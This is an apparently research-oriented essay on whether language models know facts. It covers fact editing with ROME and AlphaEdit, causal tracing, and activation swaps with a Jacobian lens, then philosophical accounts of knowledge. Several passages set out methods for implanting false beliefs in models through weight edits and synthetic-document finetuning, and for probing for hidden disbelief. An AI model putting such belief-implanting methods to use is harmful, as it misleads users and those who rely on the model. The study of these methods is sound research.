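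To edit a fact, they first averaged the activations for the subject's name over 50 short random contexts, which gave the key $k_*$. Then they searched for a value $v_*$ that would make the model predict the new answer, such as "Rome", while changing its predictions for "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible. Finally they replaced $W$ with:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

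The matrix $C$ records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the Eiffel Tower's key now retrieves the new value.

The formula also shows when the edit will disturb other facts. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. The value for another landmark with key $k$ then shifts by $(k_* \cdot k)$ times the change made for the Eiffel Tower. This shift is zero if the two keys are at right angles, and a tenth of the tower's if their dot product is 0.1. The edit can therefore be specific only if the model gives different landmarks sufficiently different keys.

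On a test with 10,000 facts, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. That figure alone is weak evidence, because retraining one layer on the new answer reached 99.6%. Paraphrases are a more informative test, because a change that fails on a new wording hasn't reached a cause shared by both wordings. When the researchers limited how far retraining could move each weight, the model gave the new answer for 92.3% of the edited statements but only 47.2% of their paraphrases. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits carried over to other wordings without changing answers about other subjects, including on a harder set of false statements. However, the edits worked in only one direction, a limit that resembles the reversal curse.

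Budding describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate, a detail that was not part of the edit. She considers such results compelling but preliminary evidence that the edited module works as a causal common factor. Generalisation and specificity were both imperfect, and the same units in a network may contribute to many unrelated answers.

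However, a successful edit shows that answers about the tower pass through a point where a new value can override them, not that the old answer, "Paris", had a single source there. The old answer could have come from many sources and still be overridden at that point.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

Hase and colleagues found that this gap matters in practice. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer, then used ROME to edit the fact at several layers. If a model stores a fact mainly in one layer, editing that layer should work especially well.

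Edits were not more successful at layers where tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to act through layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although ROME and a related method normally edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9.

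The correlation is low partly because ROME worked so well. Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing results to explain. But because edits succeed at almost any layer, their success is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. They probably succeed so widely because each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit at almost any depth can add enough "Rome" to outweigh the "Paris" that comes from elsewhere.

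Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. That could explain why edits worked across the middle of the network, but not why they also worked at layers 1 and 25 of a 28-layer model.

Causal tracing may still measure something real. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, by forcing the model to give the right answer despite a corrupted subject, tracing results did predict editing success to some extent, though the choice of layer still mattered far more. They conclude that tracing is a reasonable way to study how models store facts but doesn't identify which layer to edit.

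This weakens Budding's evidence without refuting her view. Budding notes that Davies's common factor could be spread across several layers, and causal tracing might find only part of it. A more direct test would remove the old fact instead of inserting a new one. If disabling one structure made a model unable to give the tower's location under any wording, but still able to give the tower's height, its architect and the locations of other landmarks, that structure would be a good candidate for the common cause of the original answers.

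Inserting a fact also changes a model's weights differently than learning it in training does. ROME makes an unusually simple mathematical change to a weight matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer from this change. Successfully inserting a fact is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores facts it learned in training.

### Facts that should change together

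In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues published tests of "ripple effects", which check whether an edit to one fact in a model carries over to facts that follow from it. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model's answers should also place it in Italy and no longer within walking distance of the Louvre. A model that merely repeated "Rome" might get both wrong.

A failure on these tests can be hard to interpret, because a one-sentence claim doesn't specify what else would be different if it were true. If the tower is in Rome, the Champ de Mars may have moved with it, or the tower may no longer stand there. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore wrote several paragraphs for each false claim, describing a world in which it was true and what followed from it. They then tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than GPT-J, believe the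 claim. Because nobody can know a falsehood, these experiments can show at most that a model believes something.

The researchers compared three methods. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method. They gave it the description as a series of single-sentence facts. The third was synthetic document finetuning. Another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated the claim as established fact, and the researchers trained Llama on these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

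One of the 24 claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model would apply the false claim, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. They didn't ask for the temperature in any of these tasks, but each answer could depend on it. They also tested whether the model kept to the claim when challenged, and whether truth probes classified the claim as true.

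| Method | Applies the claim in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Truth probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | usually | often gives it up | usually |
| AlphaEdit | rarely | poorly | poorly |
| Synthetic documents | usually | usually | usually |

All the methods worked poorly for egregiously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on documents about this law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage that stated it. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is probably just as egregious, so a model trained on it might plan a trip to Rome to see the tower but still mark the claim as a mistake when checking a guidebook.

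AlphaEdit often implanted one part or consequence of a claim without the rest, which gives little support to the idea that editing one association changes everything that depends on it. This standard might be unfair to a method designed for single facts, but a model that believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would have to connect that belief with other things it took to be true.

In one challenge, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Giving a trained Qwen model more time to reason also made almost no difference. One of its answers mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

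The opponent in these debates was right, so a person who knew how to weigh evidence should eventually have agreed. The test distinguishes a settled belief from something a model says because of its prompt, but it doesn't show that the belief responds well to reasons. The prompted model may have backed down because it never believed the claim, as Slocum and colleagues conclude, or because it treated the challenge as a newer instruction that replaced the older one.

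Prompting and document training scored similarly on the probes, although only the trained models reliably withstood a challenge. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 claims they hadn't implanted, and classified each claim with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from truths. They failed on the most plausible ones, which included all of the false events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it.

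The probe's ability to tell the two groups apart doesn't prove that the model disbelieves one of them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

Researchers can run the same tests on a true fact without implanting anything. If a model uses the tower's location to plan a walk, estimate a taxi fare and correct an itinerary, and keeps to that location when someone insists the tower is in Lyon, it passes the first two tests in the table. Slocum and colleagues assume that facts learned in ordinary training set the standard for genuine belief, so showing that an implanted claim behaves like such a fact doesn't by itself prove that either is a belief in the human sense.

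### Swapping a step on the way to the answer

Editing and retraining both change a model's weights. Researchers can also leave the weights alone and replace something the model computes on the way to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported such an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas changed which state capital it gave.

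The method has since developed, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it on many more questions. They began by looking for the words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in a token's activations $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

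$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's usual last step to produce a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the activations. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general readiness to say a word from how it uses that word in one sentence.

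Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude should answer "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

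They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated middle step, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to fit the new middle step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number.

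Another experiment comes closer to the test that Davies's account calls for. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the model's activations but left "France" in the prompt. With this same swap, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept had barely appeared in the lens.

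These answers share a representation of the country. The facts about each country's capital are in the weights, which the swap doesn't change. When the representation changes to "China", the model retrieves what its weights associate with China. Since the prompt never mentions China, this is good evidence that the stored association helps cause the answer, but it doesn't show whether the weights store each capital in one place.

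### Present in the activations but unused

Gurnee and colleagues also found cases in which a model represented something without using it for the task. They gave Claude passages in Spanish that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked about the passage. When they swapped it for "French", the model identified the passage as French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

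The model must have used information about the language to continue in Spanish, but apparently not the part that the lens showed. So an inner state can cause one kind of answer without affecting another, and a claim that a model uses a stored fact should specify the task. For example, an intervention that stopped the model from telling a visitor which city the Eiffel Tower is in might not stop it from completing a familiar sentence about the tower with "Paris".

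The difference also affects how to interpret probes. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, the researchers built a probe direction for that step by averaging activations, then split it into two parts. The part made up of word directions from the lens accounted for about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the word directions further on. Most of a probe direction may therefore do little to produce the answer. This could be why some truth directions, such as those Ying and colleagues tested, are easy to read but have small effects.

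The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its ability to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but when they removed these directions across a wide range of layers, its accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step fell almost to zero.

The evidence on simple recall is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues describe one-step factual recall as automatic, meaning it doesn't depend on these word directions. But performance on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, fell below that of the smaller Haiku model. One possible explanation is that trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so the model has to identify it before recalling anything. Another is that producing an answer depends more on the word directions than choosing one from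 a list does. It is therefore uncertain whether a model uses the word directions when someone simply asks where the Eiffel Tower is.

The lens also covers only part of what happens in the network. Its word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. It can name a concept only if a single token expresses it, so it works better for "Paris" than for "Champ de Mars". Even on the two larger models, 30% of the swaps on two-step questions failed, and a failure could mean either that the model worked in another way or that the lens had found the wrong direction.

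The paper's title refers to a theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can share it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, commented on the work while it was in progress, and Gurnee and colleagues revised it partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and the swaps are evidence about causes either way.

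### Looking for silent disbelief

The lens offers another way to examine implanted falsehoods. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about thousands of false claims. A prompt before each document stated the document's claim inside a special tag. They wanted the model to believe any new claim placed in the tag, without further training.

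On simple questions about claims that weren't in the training data, the original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When the original model acted on a claim, it nearly always said where the claim came from. The trained model more often asserted the claim as its own knowledge, and sometimes invented supporting details.

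A model could learn to talk this way while still representing the claim as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used the lens to count words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the middle layers. These words were much more common when the original model processed text that followed a false claim. In the trained model, they were no more common for false claims in the tag than for true ones. The test therefore showed no sign of disbelief in the trained model, though the lens couldn't have detected disbelief that took another form.

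Even so, the trained model gave up its claims under challenge more often than models trained on documents about one particular claim, though it didn't seem to mark the claims as false. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the tag. This raised its scores on some tests but made those scores harder to trust, because a model can learn to stop citing the prompt without believing the claim any more.

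## Telling knowledge from a lucky guess

A model can stick to a claim when challenged, use it in every related task, and still be right only by luck. Suppose researchers invent the claim that a certain café near the Eiffel Tower closed in March, and train a model on thousands of documents reporting it. The model then passes the tests of belief that Slocum and colleagues devised. Later the researchers discover that the café did close in March. The model had a true belief, or something like one, but hardly anyone would say it knew the café had closed.

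Knowledge therefore seems to require more than a true belief-like state. Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude luck, and they lead to different conclusions about whether language models know facts.

### Three right answers

Suppose someone asks a model where three people who worked on the Eiffel Tower were born. One is Gustave Eiffel. The model answers "Dijon", the birthplace given in encyclopedias, biographies and local histories, many of them independent of one another.

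In another invented case, the training text mentions the work of an engineer called Le Goff but never his birthplace. It does mention many other people named Le Goff, four in five of whom came from Quimper, in Brittany. Asked where the engineer was born, the model correctly answers "Quimper". But his family had lived in Paris for generations, and he was born in Quimper only because his mother went into labour while passing through. The link between surname and town led the model to the right answer, but it doesn't explain why he was born there. The case resembles Gettier's examples of justified beliefs that are true by luck.

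The last example, Marchand, is also invented. His birthplace appears on one web page, written by an amateur genealogist who fills gaps in his records with guesses. The genealogist guessed Nancy, which was correct. The model memorised the page and answers "Nancy" when asked where Marchand was born.

A user who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart. An obscure birthplace is a weaker test of whether a model has a fact than it seemed earlier, because a guesser can hit on it often. One that goes by surnames would say "Quimper" 80% of the time. If a model that has the fact says it 99% of the time, and the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, the right answer raises the probability that the model has the fact from 0.5 to only $0.99/(0.99+0.80) \approx 0.55$.

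A better test is to ask about people who never existed. If the model also places several made-up engineers named Le Goff in Quimper, it is probably guessing from the surname. Fierro and colleagues report that Biran and colleagues took a similar precaution, discarding facts that a model could predict without critical parts of the question.

### Reliable processes

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out reliabilism as a theory of justification in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that, on his version, perception and good reasoning can justify a belief, but wishful thinking can't. The share of a process's results that are true must be well above 50% but can be less than 100%, and Goldman left the exact threshold vague.

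Good grounds justify a belief only if they help produce it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Arthur justifiably believes two things that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true, so that belief is unjustified. Similarly, a model's weights might contain Le Goff's birth record, but the model might have answered "Quimper" because of his surname alone. Interventions like those described in the last section could reveal this.

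The theory is also historical. When a belief is inferred, Goldman requires the beliefs it was inferred from to be justified too, and so on back to processes that don't start from beliefs, such as perception. We therefore can't tell from a model's current state alone whether its answers are justified. Two models could have identical weights even if one was trained on careful biographies and the other on guesses that happened to match them.

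On Goldman's theory, the answer about Eiffel is clearly justified, since recalling what many independent texts agree on is a reliable process. The answer about Marchand is harder to judge, because the model may be very good at remembering what it reads, and the unreliable step was the genealogist's guess, which happened outside the model. Sanford Goldberg's version of reliabilism covers such cases. He holds that the justification of a belief acquired from a speaker depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed it. This version suits language models better, since nearly all their information about the world comes from what people wrote. It implies that the answer about Marchand is unjustified.

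Whether the answer about Le Goff is justified depends on how we describe the process that produced it.

### Which process?

Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that reliabilists have to identify the process behind a belief, and that this is hard to do. If Smith sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon, the process could be perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree in good light. Each has its own rate of success, and choosing one seems arbitrary.

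The same problem arose earlier in choosing the domain over which to measure a model's reliability. Suppose testers ask a model 10,000 questions about birthplaces. It gets 98% right on the 6,000 about famous people and 80% right on another 1,000 about obscure people whose birthplaces appeared in training. For the remaining 3,000, its only clue is the surname, and it gets 20% right. But in 100 of those 3,000, the surname is closely tied to one town, as Le Goff is, and the model gets 80% of these right. The table shows what follows for different descriptions of the process.

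| Description of the process | Questions it covers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, applied to birthplaces | 10,000 | 73% |
| Recall about famous people | 6,000 | 98% |
| Answering about obscure people | 4,000 | 35% |
| Guessing from a surname | 3,000 | 20% |
| Guessing from a surname tied to one town | 100 | 80% |
| This circuit, processing this question about Le Goff | 1 | 100% |

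Every description except the second applies to the answer about Le Goff. Under some of them the answer is unjustified, and under others it is arguably justified. Under the last it is certain to be right, but only because that description restates that the answer was correct.

Goldman has replied that people judge processes reliable without specifying them. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. This reply works for Eiffel, since the model does well on questions about famous people and the exact description of its process hardly matters. It doesn't help with Le Goff, because the process is reliable under some plausible descriptions and unreliable under others.

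Another approach is to choose the description using psychology or, for a model, the study of its mechanisms. This excludes descriptions that play no causal role, such as "answering on a Tuesday". James Beebe proposed starting with the broadest information-processing procedure behind the belief, then dividing its cases wherever a division makes a statistical difference. For Le Goff, the procedure is guessing from a surname, which succeeds 20% of the time. How closely the name is tied to one town makes a difference, so we divide the cases, and the success rate for Le Goff's group is 80%. But whether a mother was travelling also makes a difference. Dutant and Olsson object that if we keep dividing, we may end with groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so that a belief counts as reliably formed whenever it is true.

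Jack Lyons's version offers a principled place to stop narrowing the process. He defines a process by its procedure and its parameters, the psychological variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way. Lighting is relevant to vision because it affects how fast and how accurately people see. In a model, the strength of the link between "Le Goff" and "Quimper" could be a parameter because it affects the computation, but the mother's journey couldn't, because nothing in the network depends on it. If the link's strength is a parameter, the figure for Le Goff is 80%.

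Knowing the mechanism can therefore rule out most of the rows in the table. The analyst still has to choose which differences in computation matter, because a network's computation varies in countless small ways from one prompt to the next, and treating every activation as a parameter would again produce a process with a single case. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't settle whether 80% is enough. Anyone who claims that a model is reliable should name the process and the set of questions that the success rate covers.

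Even a generous verdict on Le Goff would show only that the answer was justified, not that it was more than lucky.

### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Some philosophers rule out luck by asking what would have happened if things had been slightly different. The encyclopedia gives two such conditions, sensitivity and safety. A belief is sensitive when the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. It is safe when it would be true if the person held it or, more loosely, when it couldn't easily have been false. Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity in 1981, which makes him an odd choice to represent justified true belief in Fierro and colleagues' list. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of safety.

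Safety is closely related to the external definition of knowledge. If $N$ is the set of training histories that differ only slightly from the real one, then:

$$\text{the belief that } p \text{ is safe} \iff p \text{ is true in every } h \in N \text{ in which the model believes } p$$

The external definition requires $p$ to be true in every admitted history that ends with the same weights. Safety excludes distant histories, such as those in which guidebook publishers conspire, but includes nearby ones that end with slightly different weights, so it avoids the problem that a stray comma in the training text can make the weights unique.

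The answer about Eiffel is safe, because a few changes to the corpus wouldn't make the model falsely believe he was born in Dijon. It is also sensitive, because if he had been born in another town, the biographies would presumably have named it. The answer about Le Goff is neither safe nor sensitive, because if his mother had travelled a day earlier, he would have been born in Paris and the model would still have said "Quimper".

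The simple formula for safety needs a change to handle Marchand's case. His birth in Nancy was no accident, so he was born there in all the nearby histories. The model's belief that he was born in Nancy is therefore true in every nearby history where the model holds it, and counts as safe. But the belief is still lucky, because the genealogist could easily have guessed Lille, and the model would then have believed that instead. To exclude such cases, safety has to require that the same way of forming a belief wouldn't easily have led to any false answer to the question. This raises the generality problem again, because we have to decide what counts as "the same way". Sensitivity handles the case more directly, because if Marchand had been born in Lille, a genealogist guessing at random might still have written "Nancy", and the model might still have believed it.

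### Success through competence

On virtue accounts, whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends on how the believer came to be right. Sosa calls a performance accurate if it succeeds, and apt if it succeeds because of the performer's competence. If one gust of wind blows an archer's arrow off course and a second blows it back to the target, the shot is accurate but not apt.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this distinction to correct actions with incorrect explanations. In one case, a recommendation to vectorise a program, so that it processes several numbers with each instruction, did make it faster, but the hypothesised cause, shorter delays in fetching data from memory, was wrong. The paper treats this as epistemic luck. That seems right for the explanation, but the recommendation could have drawn on competence. Someone may know from long experience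 that a change speeds up programs like this one and be wrong about why.

Linda Zagzebski's account requires more. An act of intellectual virtue must aim at the truth and reach it because of that aim. Fierro and colleagues retell her story of a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but finds an innocent man guilty on fabricated evidence. Someone secretly replaces the accused with the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The result is right because of the swap, not because of anything the judge did well.

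With Marchand, the model is in much the same position as the judge. It retained what it read, which was true because of someone else's lucky guess. With Le Goff, it applied a useful rule of thumb and got the right answer, but he was born in Quimper for reasons unrelated to the rule. With Eiffel, the model can give the right birthplace without luck because its training made it good at retaining what texts agree on, although historians and biographers deserve most of the credit.

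For Zagzebski, even the answer about Eiffel counts as knowledge only if it also results from an aim at truth, and it is unclear whether a model has such an aim. Fierro and colleagues suggest examining how a model treats its sources. A researcher would trace an answer to training text that states the fact, then use a probe to test whether the model distinguishes reliable text from unreliable text. A model that represented the genealogist's page exactly as it does a scholarly biography would fail. This is a sensible test of competence, but a model could pass it without aiming at truth if it tracked reliability only to predict text better.

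In Fierro and colleagues' survey, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition of knowledge. But only 11% of the philosophers said that current language models know anything, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Fierro and colleagues attribute such disagreements to different definitions of knowledge, and the two groups did differ over whether true belief is enough for knowledge. But their similar support for the virtue definition suggests that they also disagree about the models.

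### Knowledge that isn't built from belief

All these proposals start with a true belief and add something. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, argues that this is a mistake. He compares knowing with being red. Everything red is coloured, but we can't define being red as being coloured plus some further property, unless we mention red in specifying that property. Similarly, whatever someone knows is true, and probably also believed, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is true belief plus some other ingredient. He regards the many failed definitions since Gettier as evidence that there is no such ingredient.

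Instead, he takes knowing to be a mental state in its own right. It is the most general factive mental state, which a person is in whenever she sees, remembers or is otherwise aware that something is so. He explains belief in terms of knowledge. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, for example by relying on it when deciding what to do.

Fierro and colleagues intend their "knowledge bank" definition to capture this view. They are right that Williamson takes knowledge as basic, but the idea of a store from which known propositions could be extracted comes from Jerry Fodor, whom they cite for a "knowledge box". They also describe Williamson as a relativist who holds that the truth of a proposition depends on the agent.

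His own text contradicts this. He imagines a well-informed citizen who hasn't yet heard that Abraham Lincoln has just been assassinated. The citizen still believes that Lincoln is president and thinks he knows it, but he no longer knows it, even though any bank of propositions in his head would be unchanged. Williamson's (2005) *Précis of Knowledge and its limits* likewise presents knowledge as a mental state that depends on the knower's environment. The survey's finding that 84% of philosophers rejected the "bank" definition is therefore little evidence that they reject Williamson's view.

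Williamson's account has consequences for the three answers, though it offers no formula to apply to them. He suggests that some mental states require a particular history, as remembering requires the right causal path from the past. Nothing in the training text gave Le Goff's birthplace, so the model can't be remembering it. He also holds that whether someone knows a thing from being told depends partly on whether the informant knew it. The genealogist was guessing, so the model doesn't know where Marchand was born. If a model can be in a state such as remembering, the answer about Eiffel is a good candidate for an example. Williamson adds that the knower must grasp the proposition, so critics who deny that models understand their sentences would reject even this case.

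If a researcher in one of the earlier experiments finds a belief-like state and checks that its content is true, she has shown that the model meets two of the conditions in a traditional definition of knowledge. On Williamson's view, knowledge isn't made up of such conditions, and the researcher would also need to show how the model came to be in that state.

### What the model drew on

The accounts agree that the answer about Eiffel has a better claim to be knowledge than the one about Le Goff, and the difference lies in what produced each answer. Part of that difference is visible in the model's activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features. They found some features that respond to names the model recognises and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar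 names made a chatbot decline questions about people even when it could normally answer them, while strengthening those for familiar names made it invent facts about people it had never encountered.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in one Claude model. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. The mechanism could misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised the name and gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. A model can recognise a name without having the fact in question. If our model had read a great deal about Le Goff's ironwork, his name could be familiar and the model could confidently guess where he was born.

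Cheang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, separated false answers that draw on information about the subject from false answers that don't. Those that drew on such information came from the same recall process as correct answers and had overlapping activations. Those that didn't differed from correct answers inside the model. They conclude that the model's inner states reflect patterns of recall, not truth. On this evidence, activations might separate Eiffel from a name the model has never seen, but probably not a genealogist's correct guesses from his incorrect ones, since the model would recall both in the same way.

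Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to determine whether an answer came from the model's weights or from the prompt. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name in the passage without reading it. They removed the names the model could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them. Each prompt ended with a cue for the name. This method produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Unlike earlier studies, it didn't need prompts that contradicted the model's memory.

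They trained probes to tell the two kinds of example apart and scored them by macro-F1, which weights both kinds equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best probes scored up to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording gave some clues but far too few to explain the probes' scores. The probes also reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.99 on two other sets of questions.

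Such a probe would help when a user pastes in an article about the Eiffel Tower and then asks where it is, but it is less useful for detecting luck. Brink and colleagues counted a name as known if the model produced it in response to any of three prompts, and a guess from a surname could pass that test. The label "from the weights" therefore applies to Eiffel, Le Goff and Marchand alike. The team also found that using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%, but that using the right one didn't guarantee a correct answer.

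To separate Eiffel from Marchand, researchers have to go back to the training text. In principle, they could measure the influence of a document $d$ on an answer $a$ by training the model again without it:

$$\text{influence}(d) = \log P_{\text{with } d}(a) - \log P_{\text{without } d}(a)$$

Retraining a large model for every document takes far too much computation, so researchers use approximations. Among our three people, removing the genealogist's page should make "Nancy" much less probable. For "Quimper", the influential documents would be about other people named Le Goff, which would show that the answer was a guess. For "Dijon", removing any single document might have little effect, because so many others would remain. Searching for one decisive source could therefore make the best-supported answer look unsupported, so a tester would need to remove documents in groups.

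The documents that influence an answer aren't always the ones that state it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) traced the answers of a model with 8 billion weights to its training data. The paper's method was best at finding text that affected the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding text that contained the fact. So even if a reliable page states Eiffel's birthplace, the model may not have learned it from that page.

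### Confidence that matches accuracy

If nobody can trace an answer, the model's own confidence may show how far to trust it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true, with encouraging results. When they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, this ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

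Later results were mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before posttraining and much less so afterwards. In 2024 it tested several models on short factual questions and found that they overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. Several newer models have followed, and calibration can change with posttraining, so these results can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

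Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal by Jiang and colleagues that the probabilities of a calibrated model could separate knowledge from mere belief. Calibration alone can't do this, because the model also has to be more confident when it is more likely to be right. In the example with 10,000 questions, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 73% would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't distinguish a famous person's birthplace from a guess.

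Even if a model's confidence matched its success rate, users could judge the risk of error but not which answers the model had recalled. Suppose both were 98% for famous people, 80% for obscure people whose birthplaces it had read, and 80% for people with surnames closely tied to one town. The model would then be as confident in an obscure person's birthplace it had read as in its guess about Le Goff.

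### Knowing that one knows

An example from Laurence BonJour supports the view that a model has to be able to tell its knowledge from its guesses in order to know anything. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. This power leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that his belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't. A model that answers "Dijon" with no access to where the answer came from looks rather like Norman.

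Goldman suggested in reply that we judge Norman harshly because clairvoyance resembles processes we already distrust. Lyons argues that a basic belief is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. The story leads us to think that Norman's power didn't develop that way. A model's recall did develop through learning, within an architecture that its designers fixed, so it has a better claim to justification than clairvoyance does. People are often in the model's position too, since few who know that Paris is in France can say where they learned it.

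Williamson rejects the requirement. The citizen who hasn't heard about Lincoln can't tell that he has stopped knowing who is president, and Williamson holds that people can also know something without being in a position to know that they know it. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson held the opposite view, that awareness of knowing is part of knowing (Williamson 2022, *Where Did It Come From?*). Under the external definition, whatever knows a fact also knows that it knows it. This applies equally to a lamp, so it doesn't support Cook Wilson's view.

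If knowing did require a check of one's own reliability, the check would have to be independent. Jonathan Vogel describes Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full," she takes the tank to be full, counts the reading as correct, and eventually concludes that the gauge is always right. A model does something similar if it answers "Quimper" and then confirms the answer using the same association between surname and town. Measuring calibration avoids this circularity because testers compare the model's confidence with answers they have checked independently.

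Low confidence can still count against knowledge if it makes someone reluctant to rely on the answer. Williamson discusses a student who gives the correct dates of battles from history lessons she has forgotten, but thinks she is guessing. He finds it unclear whether she knows or even believes the dates, because she is hardly disposed to rely on them. A model that answers "possibly Dijon" when asked where Eiffel was born might be like this student, or it might only have learned to sound cautious. One could find out by asking it, without mentioning his birthplace, to plan a tour of Eiffel's life and seeing whether the tour begins in Dijon.

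## Arguments that language models know nothing

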